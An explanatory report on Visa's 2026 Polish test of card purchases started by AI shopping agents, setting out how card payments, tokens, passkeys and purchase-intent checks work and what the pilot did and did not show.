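# Visa's test of purchases by AI agents with Polish banks, payment firms and shops

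## How card payments work and what changes when software buys

In Warsaw on 3 November 2026, the card network Visa presented a test in which an AI agent chose goods in real Polish online shops and started card payments, with the buyer approving each payment. Five banks, several payment firms and three shops took part. The aim was to find out whether agents can start purchases over existing payment systems without weakening those systems' safeguards, according to *Zakupy agentowe muszą być bezpieczne. Visa testuje rozwiązanie w Polsce* (2026), a report on the presentation in the newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

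### The parties to a card payment

A card payment in an online shop passes through several firms. For example, a customer might buy a book from Empik, a Polish chain of book and media shops, with a Visa card from PKO Bank Polski, and PayU might handle the payment. All of these companies took part in the test, but Empik and PayU are paired here only for illustration.

PKO Bank Polski is the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, keeps the account behind it and decides whether to approve each payment. PayU is a payment operator, a firm that connects online shops to cards and other ways of paying. It can also be the acquirer, the firm that accepts card payments on a shop's behalf and passes the money on to the shop. Twaróg (2026), in *My Agent powered by Visa. Polska gotowa na sztuczną inteligencję w handlu*, lists PayU among the acquirers in the Polish test, and PayU advertises a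 card licence for 31 European markets. At other shops, the payment operator and the acquirer may be separate companies. The Polish term for an acquirer is *agent rozliczeniowy*, literally "settlement agent", which is unrelated to AI agents, although some Polish articles about the test use both terms.

Visa, the card network, carries payment messages between issuers and acquirers and sets the rules that both follow. *Schematy płatnicze* (2024), from Poland's central bank, NBP, defines a payment scheme as a set of rules for issuing cards or other payment instruments, for acquiring, and for processing the transactions. In a three-party scheme, one company is the only issuer and the only acquirer. Visa runs a four-party scheme, made up of the cardholder, the issuer, the acquirer and the shop. The network is not counted as a party. A bank that issues cards only under another organisation's logo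 adopts that organisation's rules and does not run its own scheme. PKO Bank Polski is in this position when it issues a Visa card.

Visa does not issue cards, extend credit or set rates or fees for cardholders, according to its annual report (Visa, 2025). It can design a way for an AI agent to start a payment, but the bank that issued the card still decides whether the payment goes through.

### From checkout to settlement

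The customer puts the book in the basket, gives a delivery address and chooses to pay by card. PayU's *Payment with debit and credit cards* describes a version in which the customer then types in the card number, expiry date and security code, and the shop sends the transaction data to PayU. As acquirer, PayU passes the data to Visa over Visa's processing network, VisaNet. Visa forwards the data to PKO Bank Polski, which checks the account balance or credit line and approves or declines the payment. The bank's decision returns by the same route, normally within seconds.

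If the bank approves the payment, it reserves the money on the customer's account and the shop receives a confirmation. The shop has only a promise of payment at this point, but it can now send the goods. Under PayU's *Dalsze wytyczne* (2026), part of its terms for shops, PayU accepts no responsibility if a shop ships an order before the confirmation arrives.

The promised payment then goes through two more stages, clearing and settlement. In clearing, the acquirer and the issuer exchange the final details of the transaction through the network, so that both have the same record of who owes what. In settlement, the issuer charges the customer's account and pays the acquirer the price minus an interchange fee, which the issuer keeps. The acquirer then pays the shop the price minus its own charge, the merchant discount.

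Suppose the book costs 100 złoty, the interchange fee is 0.20 złoty and the merchant discount is 1 złoty. PKO Bank Polski takes 100 złoty from the customer and pays PayU 99.80. PayU pays Empik 99 and keeps 0.80, from which it covers its costs. Visa also charges issuers and acquirers its own fees, which it sets separately from the interchange fee and the merchant discount. The amounts are invented, but the order of the deductions follows Visa's annual report.

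None of these steps depends on how the book got into the basket. The messages between PayU, Visa and the bank concern an amount, a shop and a card, so Visa could try agents on its existing network. Most of the difficulties arise when somebody chooses the goods and when somebody consents to pay for them.

### Authentication and authorisation

Two checks protect the payment. Authentication tests whether the person approving it is the cardholder. Authorisation is the issuer's decision to approve or refuse the payment.

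PayU's account of a card purchase separates authorisation from the identity check. Authorisation checks that the card is active and that the account holds enough money. For the identity check, PayU uses EMV 3DS, a technical standard that lets the shop's side of the payment ask the issuer to verify the buyer, often with a prompt in the bank's mobile app. PayU lists this check after authorisation, but in an ordinary 3DS payment it comes first, so that the issuer has the result when it decides whether to approve the payment. European law usually requires two independent proofs of identity for this check, a rule known as strong customer authentication (SCA).

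A payment can pass the funds check and fail authentication, or the reverse. A thief who has copied the details of an active, well-funded card would pass the funds check, and authentication is meant to stop him. A genuine cardholder with an empty account will pass authentication, but the bank will refuse the payment.

The third thing is the buyer's consent to buy particular goods at a particular price from a particular shop, and "approval" is the clearest word for it. Polish reports often use *autoryzacja* for this too. Rzeczpospolita, for example, writes that every transaction in the test needed the buyer's authorisation, meaning that the buyer had to confirm it with a fingerprint or another biometric. The bank could still have declined the payment afterwards.

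In an ordinary purchase, people have little reason to separate approval from authentication. A customer buying a book chooses it, sees the total and presses the button, then confirms the payment in the banking app. A matching fingerprint and a sufficient balance don't show that the book is the right one, but that question rarely arises because the customer chose it. When software chooses, much more depends on the confirmation in the app, which may be the only thing the customer does in the whole purchase.

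### Why tokens replaced stored card numbers

Visa reports that buyers typed in their card details for 16 percent of its online transactions in 2025, down from 44 percent in 2019. In the rest, they used a card the shop had on file or a payment button, such as a digital wallet's.

Storing card numbers is convenient but gives criminals a target. A card number works at any shop that accepts the card, so a criminal who breaks into one shop's database can try the stolen numbers at thousands of others. The industry responded by introducing tokens, substitute numbers that stand for cards and work only under set conditions. *The What, Why and How of EMV Payment Tokenisation*, from EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical standards for card payments, defines tokenisation as replacing the card number with a unique alternative value that can be restricted in where and how it is used. A token may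 be limited to a single shop or to one of the customer's devices.

The payment then runs almost as before. Empik would hold a token in place of the customer's card number and send it to PayU when the customer orders. The network matches the token to the card, and PKO Bank Polski approves or declines the payment as usual. If someone steals the token from Empik and tries it at another shop, the payment should fail because the token's conditions do not allow its use there. EMVCo (2024) calls these conditions domain restriction controls and says they make stolen payment data less valuable. In Visa's system, a token includes cryptographic information as well as the substitute number.

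Tokens accounted for 4 percent of Visa's online transactions in September 2019 and 54 percent in September 2025, by which time Visa had created more than 16 billion of them. Visa credits tokens with more than 35 percent lower fraud in 2024 and a rise of nearly five percent in authorisations for online sellers. Visa sells the service, however, and some of the difference may reflect which shops adopted tokens first. The basic security argument does not depend on these figures, because a credential that works in one place is less useful to a thief than one that works everywhere.

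A token limits where a payment credential works. It does not establish who is using it or whether the purchase should be approved, so authentication and authorisation are still necessary. Tokens are attractive for agents because their conditions can be adjusted. A token can be restricted to one shop or one phone, so in principle it can also be restricted to one agent, and the customer never has to give the agent the card number.

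### From assistants to agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task for a person, in this case finding goods and starting a payment. In agentic commerce, such an agent does some or all of the searching, choosing and paying. *Visa i polskie banki testują zakupy z agentami AI*, a November 2026 article on the Polish site Interaktywnie.com, describes the usual sequence: the user says what they need and sets criteria and limits, then the agent compares products, picks one and, in some versions, starts the purchase.

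Many people already use AI to help choose what to buy. The assistant suggests a few products, perhaps with prices and links. The customer then opens the shop's page, reads the description, fills the basket and pays, so the shop deals with a human visitor and the bank with an ordinary payment. A bad recommendation costs the customer nothing unless they act on it.

Unlike the assistant, an agent also puts the book in the basket, supplies the delivery details and sends the shop a token for the customer's card. In an April press release, Visa (2026) described the change as a move from answering questions to "searching, deciding, and ultimately paying" on behalf of consumers and businesses. If the agent chooses wrongly, the error is in an order with a payment waiting for approval, rather than in a list that the customer may ignore.

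At the Warsaw presentation, Visa's representatives used a three-level scale for how much an agent may do alone, according to iMagazine's *Sztuczna inteligencja w roli kupującego. Visa pokazuje pilotaż handlu agentowego* (2026). The Polish test was at the second level, where a human constantly supervises the agent. At the third level, the agent would manage a budget and buy without asking first, for instance when it finds a cheaper flight or reorders dog food.

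In the same article, Dariusz Hałas argues that the second level gives the customer an advanced recommendation engine joined to automatic basket-filling, not a servant who handles the shopping alone. This seems a fair description of the customer's experience. For the firms in the payment chain, though, the second level is already a real change, because software visits the shop, assembles the order and submits the payment data, whether or not a person gives a fingerprint at the end.

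It also matters who runs the agent. Twaróg reports that Mateusz Oleksy, who heads Visa in Poland, said at the presentation that the company does not aim to build an agent for individual consumers. Visa wants to supply the payment layer to banks and shops that make their own agents. Empik would know an agent it ran on its own site, but an independent agent that searched many shops would be unfamiliar to all of them. The maker of an independent agent would also have no obvious place in the four-party model. The central bank defines the rules of a payment scheme as covering issuing, acquiring and processing, and a company that only makes a shopping agent does none of these.

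### What the bank, the shop and the buyer need to know

When an agent makes a purchase, it is harder for the card issuer to establish that the customer consented. In an ordinary online shop, a person presses the button to buy and pay. *Agent AI zrobi zakupy za klienta*, published on Interaktywnie.com in August 2026, argues that with an agent, a firm must be able to verify, limit and revoke the customer's consent. A bank would need evidence that the cardholder gave the instruction. It would also need to know the instruction's limits, for example up to 100 złoty and only for books, and whether the customer had since withdrawn it. The Polish test avoided the hardest version of this problem by asking the buyer to confirm every payment, and the banks kept their existing controls. An agent at Visa's third level would buy while the customer was asleep or at work, so the bank would have to rely on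 consent given days or weeks earlier.

Shops have to tell legitimate agents from hostile bots, because blocking all automated visitors would turn away paying customers and admitting them all would let in fraud. Online shops have long defended themselves against bots that copy prices, buy up scarce goods for resale or test stolen card numbers in bulk. A legitimate agent can look much the same to a shop, since it is also automated, may move through pages faster than a person and ignores advertising banners. Stefanie Ahammer, Visa's country manager for Austria, said in medianet.at's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026) that shops must know who is buying from them and that payment firms need to be sure they can process agents' payments smoothly.

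Buyers worry about who pays for a mistake. In a survey that Visa presented in Warsaw, 62 percent of respondents feared that an agent might buy something without their consent. Small and medium-sized online sellers also raised the issue of liability.

Card payments already have two ways of returning money to the buyer. PayU's *Card payment (Visa and Mastercard)* distinguishes a refund, which the seller starts, from a chargeback, which the cardholder starts and a bank decides. Both developed around familiar disputes, such as a parcel that never arrived, faulty goods or a card used by a stranger. Under its terms, PayU is not a party to the contract between shop and customer and does not consider complaints that the shop performed that contract badly.

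This arrangement doesn't handle an agent's error well. Tying a token to a particular agent can limit unauthorised use, but *Visa i polskie banki testują zakupy z agentami AI* points out that someone must still decide who is responsible for choosing the product and for making sure it matches the customer's instructions. Suppose the customer wanted a book in the English original, the agent ordered the Polish translation, and the customer confirmed the payment without noticing. Empik has delivered the book the agent ordered, PKO Bank Polski has paid an amount the customer approved, and the company that made the agent may have no contract with either the shop or the bank.

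## What Visa tested in Poland

In Poland, Visa tested whether shops, payment firms and banks can use their existing systems to handle a purchase that an AI agent starts. The test was not meant to settle the later question of who pays when an agent orders the wrong book. *Visa i polskie banki testują zakupy z agentami AI* points out that the banks were not launching a joint service or a new payment method for all their customers.

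### How the test worked

The cardholder set the agent's instructions and limits. Rzeczpospolita reports that the whole purchase, from browsing to approval, could happen in one app. In an ordinary online purchase in Poland, the buyer often goes from the shop's site to the payment operator's page and then to the bank's app, and some buyers give up before paying.

Visa ran the test with real payments in shops that were open for business, using the live systems that also carry ordinary customers' payments. A successful purchase under these conditions is more informative than one in a test copy of a payment system, which may lack a live shop's fraud filters and untidy product data.

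The test was not fully realistic, because the shops had agreed to take part and expected the agent. At other shops, strict bot defences might block an unannounced agent before it can put anything in the basket.

The test left the issuers' controls and the other payment safeguards unchanged, so little about the payment differed except who put the order together and started it. If PKO Bank Polski, for example, approved a payment for a book that an agent had ordered, that would be good evidence that the bank's usual rules do not automatically block such payments. It would be much weaker evidence that the bank could spot an agent that a criminal had taken over, because the published accounts describe only purchases in which the agent followed the cardholder's instructions.

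### Who took part

The Interaktywnie.com article has the longest list of participants, with 14 companies besides Visa. The table groups them by role and adds what each group could learn, according to the article.

| Role | Participants | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that issue cards | PKO Bank Polski, mBank, Bank Millennium, Credit Agricole, Nest Bank | Whether purchases by agents fit their authentication and authorisation procedures |
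| Financial technology firm, listed alongside the issuers | PayPo | As for the banks |
| Payment operators, acquirers and shop software | PayU, Autopay, Autopay Mobility, Przelewy24, IdoSell | How to process agents' payments in existing systems |
| Shops | Empik, MegaDron, Tortli | How visits by agents affect the shop |

Some of the companies don't fit neatly into the table's categories. PayPo is best known for letting shoppers pay later. IdoSell provides software that other companies use to run their online shops. Twaróg, writing in the business daily Puls Biznesu, calls it an e-commerce platform, while Rzeczpospolita lists it among the payment operators and acquirers.

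The reports also disagree about one acquirer. Twaróg lists PayU, Autopay and Nexi, while Rzeczpospolita and Interaktywnie.com list Przelewy24 instead of Nexi. The two names probably refer to the same participant, because Nexi, an Italian payments group, merged in 2021 with Nets, a Danish company that already owned Przelewy24. Przelewy24 itself announced live testing with Visa under the Agentic Ready program in a notice of 3 November. Only Interaktywnie.com lists Autopay Mobility. Its name suggests that it is an affiliate of Autopay, so other journalists may have counted the two as one. Rzeczpospolita introduces its list of banks with "among others", so there may be participants that no report has named.

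Przelewy24 wrote in its notice that it and Visa "have launched live testing", which suggests that the work was still going on in November, whereas the newspapers describe a test that Visa had already carried out. Unlike the other accounts, the notice also described purchases "handled end-to-end by artificial intelligence", up to and including the final payment. This overstates the AI's role, because no payment in the test went through without the buyer's approval.

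PayU and the five banks do not appear to have published accounts of their own part. PayU has said more about a different trial, with BLIK, the Polish mobile payment system. In PayU's *First BLIK transaction in agentic commerce*, BLIK's vice president Monika Król describes an agent that can handle the whole purchase, from watching an offer to paying for it, within limits the user has set and with the user's prior authorisation. PayU is preparing for agents on two competing payment systems, so its part in Visa's test does not mean that it has chosen cards.

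The banks' views are harder to establish. According to Interia Biznes' *Wkrótce świat opanują agenci. "Będą kupować nam wszystko"*, banks are sceptical about Visa's plans for shopping agents, citing high costs and a lack of spectacular results in the sector. A sceptical bank can still join a test, since it is a fairly cheap way to find out whether the scepticism is justified.

### The My Agent demonstration

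At the presentation in Warsaw, Visa demonstrated the technology with an app called My Agent. It looks like a messaging app, and Twaróg reports that it can run on a phone or a computer, inside a bank's app or on a shop's website.

In the example, the user asks for a present for a friend who likes English-language books similar to the Harry Potter series. The agent suggests titles, confirms the delivery address and pays. Of the three shops in the test, Empik is the obvious choice for this order.

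According to *Tak będą wyglądać internetowe zakupy. Tylko zatwierdzasz, reszta robi się sama* (Tokarz, 2026), the agent fills in the order, including the delivery method, and starts the payment with a token. The buyer checks the amount and the contents of the basket, then approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan using Visa Payment Passkeys, Visa's method for confirming a cardholder's identity on their own device.

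To fulfil the gift request, the agent has to work out what "in the style of" means, find books in English rather than Polish translations, and offer something the shop can deliver. But dozens of fantasy novels would be acceptable, so an audience would find it hard to notice a mediocre choice. A request for a particular edition, with a maximum price and delivery by Friday, would have been a stricter test, because anyone could see whether the agent had met the conditions.

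It is also unclear how widely My Agent searched. iMagazine writes that the agent selected goods from the shop's own range. Tokarz writes that it matches the request to offers in partners' databases, but also that it compares goods available online. The three participating shops could not have provided much of a price comparison in any case, since MegaDron sells drones and its prices would not help someone looking for a fantasy novel.

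When an agent on Empik's site recommends a book, the buyer knows that it is choosing from Empik's stock, as a shop assistant would. If the same chat window were in a bank's app, the buyer might assume that the agent had searched the whole market. Hałas warns in iMagazine that a buyer who sees a finished summary may approve it in a fraction of a second, without asking whether the agent missed a cheaper offer from a shop with no technical connection to the agent.

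Visa showed a video of the purchase. According to iMagazine, the video recorded a real transaction on live systems, made through the demonstration app, and it ran without problems. Rzeczpospolita also describes the app as a demonstration that Visa does not intend for consumers.

At the press conference, Oleksy, Visa's head in Poland, said the payment layer Visa wants to supply includes security and a way to confirm what the customer intends to buy. Each company would use its own technology for the conversation between customer and agent. He said Visa had tested the layer in production in Poland and that it was ready for banks and shops to adopt.

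Most of what the audience could see on the screen was the part that other companies will have to build. Even if My Agent suggested good books, a future customer of mBank or Empik could infer very little from that about the agent those companies might offer. The token, the passkey and the messages to the bank would carry over to other agents, but they are almost invisible in a demonstration.

### What Visa published about the results

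Visa does not appear to have published detailed results. Accounts of the presentation give no dates for the test purchases, number of transactions, basket sizes or failure rate. It is also unclear whether the cardholders were ordinary customers or, as is equally possible in an early trial, employees of the banks or Visa.

The number of transactions matters because a short run of successes is compatible with quite a high failure rate. In an invented example, if testers made 30 purchases and all of them worked, they could rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This is because a system with a 9.5 percent failure rate would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.905³⁰) of completing 30 purchases in a row. With 300 purchases and no failures, the limit would fall to about 1 percent. A single successful recording is therefore too little evidence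 for a shop to predict how thousands of orders would go.

One overall failure rate would not be enough to act on, because a purchase by an agent can fail in several places:

- The agent chooses a product that does not match the instructions.
- The shop's website blocks the agent, or the agent cannot complete the order form.
- The buyer looks at the basket and refuses to approve it.
- The identity check fails on the buyer's device.
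- The issuer declines the payment.

A different company would have to fix each of these problems. If issuing banks declined many payments, they would need to look at their fraud rules, while a high rate of rejected baskets would suggest a problem with the agent. A bank would also want to compare the figures with those for ordinary purchases at the same shops, since people abandon baskets and banks decline payments even when no agent is involved.

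Nobody outside the project seems to have checked Visa's account of the procedure, although the press repeated it. Rzeczpospolita and Interaktywnie.com use almost the same Polish sentence to explain that the agent followed the cardholder's instructions and stayed within the cardholder's limits. Visa had used a very similar description in English four months earlier, for its purchases in other European countries. The journalists most likely worked from the same press material, so their agreement confirms only what Visa said about the procedure. The percentages in the coverage come from surveys presented alongside the test, not from the purchases.

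Public reports show that at least one purchase by an AI agent went through on live systems, with a real shop and the buyer's approval. Visa and its partners say there were others, and nothing in the reports gives a reason to doubt this. No one outside the companies involved knows how often the process works.

### The launch moves to 2027

Early in 2026, Oleksy told Puls Biznesu that the first services of this kind would reach the Polish market before the end of the year. At the November press conference, he admitted that he had been wrong and said they would arrive "somewhat later", in the following year, according to Twaróg.

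Between those two statements, Oleksy was more optimistic in an interview with Piotr Sobolewski, *Visa is finalizing an AI shopping agent*. Visa had by then announced the first agent transactions with PKO Bank Polski and mBank, and Oleksy said Poland was "already at the production stage". He said Visa and a partner he would not name had designed an agent from scratch and would present it within weeks. He called it the first real production deployment and said others were being prepared.

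My Agent may have been the result, but it does not closely match what Oleksy described, which was a deployment and a single partner. In November, Visa presented a demonstration app it had developed with a coalition of companies, with no launch date. Tokarz notes that there are no details yet of when any particular bank's customers might get a finished service.

In the same interview, Oleksy said that Visa had helped to design an agent, but also that "we are not building the AI agents themselves". Both statements can be true if Visa helps a partner to design an agent that the partner will run. That would also fit his November remark about consumer agents. Shoppers are therefore unlikely to be able to download a Visa agent in 2027, and any service is more likely to appear inside a shop's or bank's app or website.

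Oleksy expects the first agents to come from shops. He distinguished between a closed loop, in which a retailer puts an agent in its own online store, and an open loop, in which a general chat platform becomes a new sales channel for many retailers. He thinks Poland will lean towards the closed loop, because companies see agents mainly as a way to make purchases smoother for customers. Opening a new sales channel would also cost them much more. If he is right, the first Polish agents will avoid some of the hardest problems, since a shop can easily recognise its own agent, but they will be less useful to buyers who want to compare shops.

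In his quoted remarks in November, Oleksy gave no reason for the delay. The payment technology is unlikely to be the main one, because he called it ready. He had told Sobolewski that the building blocks for such a transaction were already on the market and that the key element was "having an agent and integrating it into the process". Shops and banks have to do most of that work, and a company that doubts the returns has little reason to hurry. iMagazine explains that European law is an obstacle for agents that buy without asking, but the law does not obviously explain the delay to purchases that the customer approves one by one. Visa designed the Polish test with the European rules in mind.

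### How Agentic Ready works for a bank

The Polish test was part of Agentic Ready, Visa's program for companies that want to try out payments started by AI agents. The program began with card issuers, which could test these payments with Visa and selected shops, according to the launch announcement of 17 March 2026 (Visa, 2026).

The bank then tests the stages of a payment with live cards and real shops. Visa listed four of these stages in its April announcement: card enrolment, tokenisation, authentication and authorisation. For example, a test in which an agent buys a book from Empik with a PKO Bank Polski card might go as follows. The cardholder registers the card for use with the agent, and the bank checks that the person adding it is the holder. The network creates a token for the card. The agent orders the book, and the cardholder confirms the payment with a passkey. Finally, PKO's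 systems approve or decline the request.

At each stage the bank can see whether its systems work as they should. Its fraud software might, for example, decline a payment the customer wanted because the order was placed unusually fast. Visa also wants participants to look for operational gaps before payments by agents become common. A bank might discover that the payment works but that its call centre cannot tell an agent's order from an ordinary one when a customer complains.

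Ordinary customers should notice no change during the trials. Tom Riley of Nationwide, a British building society in the first group of participants, said in the March announcement that customer payments would "continue as normal throughout these trials".

Visa's announcements don't define when a bank becomes "ready", the term used in the program's name. They mention no minimum number of purchases, no required approval rate and no certificate at the end.

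In a press release of 2 July, the nearest thing to a public milestone, Visa (2026) named the issuers that had completed live purchases by agents at participating shops, with passkeys to authenticate the buyer. On that wording, a bank could make the list with one successful purchase. Banco Santander had already publicised one such purchase in March, of a book bought with a Visa card from its Spanish bank. "Agentic Ready" is therefore a sign that a bank is taking part in tests, but it does not guarantee that the bank's cards will work with every agent.

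### From 21 issuers to shops and payment firms

Visa launched the program first in Europe, including the UK, because tokens and passkeys were already widely used there. The March announcement named 21 issuers, none of them Polish. However, one, the Portuguese bank Millennium BCP, owns a majority of Bank Millennium, which later took part in the Polish test. At this stage the purchases took place with selected shops in what Visa called controlled production environments.

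Visa quickly expanded the program outside Europe. On 29 April it announced that the program would reach more than 85 partners in Asia Pacific and Latin America, and a day later Visa (2026) said that more than 50 of them were in Asia Pacific. On 5 May Visa (2026) announced an extension to issuers in Canada. In the United States, Visa had already made its wider set of services for agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce, available to many agents and partners by April, and live transactions were taking place.

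On 20 May, Visa launched its program for purchases by AI agents in the region it calls Central and Eastern Europe, Middle East and Africa. Visa (2026) named 34 first participants, including Emirates NBD in Dubai and Monobank and PrivatBank in Ukraine. None of them is a Polish bank, although the region's name includes Central Europe. Rzeczpospolita describes the Polish test as part of the European program.

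In a July press release, Visa reported that agents had moved beyond "controlled storefronts" and were now buying from independent shops. It named four: the travel company lastminute.com, the British retailer Frasers, Cleverbridge and BrickDepot. The test had also grown to include more than 30 European issuers. Visa listed 31, including mBank and PKO Bank Polski, so two of the five banks in the Polish test had some experience of agents' purchases before November.

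The July list also gives a rough idea of how quickly participants progressed. Of the 21 issuers Visa named in March, 11 appear on it under the same name. The other ten did not necessarily fail, since some may have started later and others may have been represented by a sister company, as Erste Bank Oesterreich could have been by Česká spořitelna, which is in the same group. But evidently not every bank that joined the program completed a live purchase at an independent shop within three and a half months. Alessandro Petazzi, the head of lastminute.com, described the work at the time as "early days".

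Compared with July, the Polish test added three banks and, more importantly, a set of local companies on the shops' side. A Polish shop may depend on PayU, Przelewy24 or IdoSell for its connection to card payments. If that company cannot handle an agent's order, the order fails even if the customer's bank can handle it.

Soon afterwards, in the week of 19 November, Visa announced that shops, acquirers and other payment firms could also join the program, according to Cyprus Mail's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe* (2026). More than 40 European banks were already in it by then. medianet.at reports that more than 85 companies took part in the expansion from the start, among them Adyen, Stripe, Worldline and Nexi. This is a different group from the 85 or so partners that Visa had announced for Asia Pacific and Latin America in April.

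The new participants can test how to recognise a trustworthy agent and reliably accept its payment, with both consumer and business cards. The expansion includes the Visa Acceptance Platform, which handles payments, fraud protection and chargebacks for shops, so Visa may also gain customers for its other services among the companies it helps to prepare.

Klarna, Revolut and Nexi are on both the July list of issuers and the list of November participants because they serve cardholders as well as shops. Most companies handle only one side of a payment. A bank that has tested its cards with four foreign retailers still does not know how those cards will work when an agent buys from a small Polish shop. Visa expects more banks, shops and payment firms to join during 2027, when Oleksy now expects the first Polish services.

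## Giving an agent a card it can use

Agentic Ready builds on Visa Intelligent Commerce, a set of Visa services that let agents pay by card. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes a company that puts an agent on its own website and takes payment through its own systems, as Empik might. Other Visa pages for developers also cover independent agents that buy from another company's shop. Visa does not appear to have published the technical details of the Polish test, but the test used tokens and passkeys in much the same way as these documents describe, so its steps were probably similar.

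The guide began as a pilot release in September 2025, and its December edition still warns that some features may contain bugs, so details may have changed since.

### Registering the agent

Before an agent can use anyone's card, the company that runs it has to register with Visa. Visa gives the company a token requestor ID, a number that identifies who requested a token. The company also registers the agent under the Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa's method for shops to identify visiting agents, so that Visa can verify the agent's digital signature when the agent asks to pay. Visa must approve each move from the test environment to certification and then to live cards, so it can stop an agent before any customer uses it.

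A small company can instead go through an intermediary, which Visa calls an agent enabler. Juspay, an Indian payments firm, documents such a service. The enabler holds the token requestor ID and adds a separate identifier for the agent to every message, so the link between a token and a particular agent depends partly on how carefully the enabler keeps its clients separate.

The cardholder's bank has no role at this stage in Visa's instructions. It comes in when one of its customers adds a card.

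### Enrolling the card and checking the cardholder

Suppose the customer from the earlier example wants an agent to buy books with a PKO Bank Polski card. In the guide, the customer enters the card details on the company's website. The company sends the number to Visa's vault, which stores it and returns a reference for later requests. The company therefore handles the full card number at least once, unless it uses a specialist such as Basis Theory (*Agentic Credentials for Purchases*) to collect the card details. Visa is also piloting a way for the bank to pass the card details over directly.

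In the enrolment request, the company sends Visa the card details, the customer's phone number and country, an identifier such as an email address, and the device's make and internet address. Visa accepts only credit, debit and prepaid cards that work with its current token system, and it marks the enrolment as pending until the customer proves their identity.

Visa's passkey service then sends PKO Bank Polski a request to let the customer set up a passkey for this card on this device. The bank can approve the request or challenge the customer through a one-time code sent by text message, email or online banking, a confirmation in the bank's app, or a phone call. A customer who fails the challenge cannot finish setting up the passkey.

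Here the bank judges a lasting link between a card and a device before any purchase is made, rather than a single purchase as in an ordinary online payment. Later payments with the same card and device can use the passkey without another identity check by the bank. Visa presents this as an advantage because it makes checkout quicker.

It also makes enrolment an attractive target. A thief with stolen card details who gets through the bank's challenge would have a passkey on his own phone, and every later purchase would look properly authenticated. If the challenge is a code sent by text message, he may only need to trick the customer into reading it out. A bank that accepts weak proof of identity at enrolment therefore gets little benefit from the passkey checks on later purchases.

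### Issuing a token for one agent

Once the customer has passed the check, Visa can activate a token for the agent. Unlike a token limited to one shop, an agent's token has to work at many, so it is restricted mainly by who may use it. Visa says that only that agent can use the token, and only to buy on the user's behalf.

The company behind the agent keeps a reference to the token and can show the customer the card's last four digits. From then on, only Visa and the bank need the real card number.

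The customer can cancel the token without replacing the plastic card, which would be much harder if the agent had the card number. A customer who uses several agents can have a separate token for each, so a problem with one does not have to interrupt the others.

### Recording the customer's instructions

The next step has no equivalent in an ordinary card payment. When the customer asks for something, the agent sends Visa a record of the request, which Visa calls a purchase intent. The record must contain:

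- the amount above which Visa should decline the purchase, and its currency
- the time at which the permission expires
- a description of what the customer wants
- how and when the customer's identity was checked, and with what result

The agent can add a preferred shop, a quantity, a schedule for repeat purchases and the customer's own words. For the book, the record might contain the words "English original, not the Polish translation", a limit of 100 złoty and an expiry on Friday evening. Visa returns an instruction number, which the agent must quote when it asks to pay.

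If the customer still has to confirm their identity, the record stays pending, according to documentation from CyberSource, a payments company that Visa owns. Changing the record also requires evidence of an identity check. Without that requirement, the spending limit would be ineffective if an agent could raise it on its own, for example from 100 złoty to 1,000.

Visa's documents differ on when the customer confirms. In the guide, the customer confirms a budget and a description when submitting the request, before the agent has shown any products. On Visa's product page, a fictional cardholder called Julie first picks a pair of shoes, then confirms that choice with her passkey. The Warsaw demonstration was closer to Julie's case, since the buyer saw the basket before approving the payment.

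From the record, Visa also learns what the customer was looking for, and the agent may later send it product names and a delivery address. Visa would not normally have this information. If the customer agrees, the agent can also ask Visa for signals based on the customer's past purchases and use them to improve its suggestions.

### Releasing the payment credentials

After the customer chooses a book, the agent asks Visa for the credentials to pay for it. The request must include the shop's name, country and web address, and the exact amount. Visa checks the agent's signature and compares the request with the recorded instruction. If the book costs 120 złoty and the limit is 100, Visa should refuse, and no payment will reach the shop or the bank.

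If the request passes, the agent receives the token with a cryptogram, a one-time code that shows the token's use is genuine. An agent on the shop's own website can send both through the shop's payment system. An independent agent can send them to the shop through a programming interface or enter them in the guest checkout form. Using the form lets the agent buy from many more shops, provided their bot defences don't block it before checkout.

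The code expires after a set period, which is 10,080 minutes (seven days) in the guide's sample request. A developer could choose a shorter period, which would give a thief less time to use the code but might cause trouble if the shop charges the card only when it ships the goods.

### Comparing the payment with the instructions

Visa first checks the agent's request before releasing the credentials, to stop an agent that exceeds its instructions. It then compares the shop's payment request, which arrives through the shop's acquirer, with what the agent asked for. If the agent obtained credentials for 89 złoty at Empik, a charge for 890 złoty or from an unknown electronics shop should fail.

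Comparing the shops is difficult because the agent identifies the shop by its name and web address, while the acquirer uses its own identifiers, which may belong to a parent company with a different name. On a marketplace, the website and the seller may be separate businesses. Visa says the system still needs a way to link the two sets of identifiers. Without a reliable link, a strict comparison would block genuine purchases, while a loose one would accept some wrong shops. Comparing amounts could cause similar problems, for example when a shop splits an order into two parcels and charges for each separately.

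PKO Bank Polski then decides whether to approve the payment, as usual, and can refuse even if everything has matched. After the payment, the agent reports the amount, shop and outcome to Visa, which can use the report to track the purchase and help with any dispute. Because the report is the agent's own account, it is more useful alongside the shop's records than in place of them.

It is less clear how much of this reaches the bank. Token payments normally carry the token requestor ID, and Visa's onboarding form for enablers has a requestor type called "AI_AGENT". A bank should therefore be able to tell an agent's payment from one made with a card a shop has on file. The bank can also receive a code for how the buyer proved their identity. The guide's sample responses use 05, which means full authentication, and 07, which means none. Ordinary online payments use the same codes, so banks can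 apply their existing fraud rules to them.

The customer's instructions would be more valuable to a bank, but Visa's public developer pages do not list which parts of them, if any, it sends to issuers. PYMNTS's *Thredd and Visa Enable AI-Powered Card Payments for EU* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that issuers receive part of them. It reports that Thredd, which processes payments for card issuers, announced fraud rules that look for departures from the limits a user has set, and such rules need some information about those limits. A bank joining Agentic Ready would do well to ask Visa exactly which fields it sends.

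### Other ways for an agent to pay

A builder does not have to use Visa's agent tokens. The main alternatives differ in where they work and how much damage a theft could do.

| Way of paying | What the agent uses | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored card number | The full number, expiry date and security code | Try to buy from any shop that takes the card, until the bank blocks it |
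| Single-use virtual card | A new number that works for one purchase | Spend up to its limit before the real purchase, and nothing afterwards |
| Agent-specific token | A token and a one-time code for a named shop and amount | Very little elsewhere, if Visa's comparisons work |
| Wallet the agent controls | A signing key with access to a balance | Spend up to the agent's limit, possibly with no way to reverse the payments |

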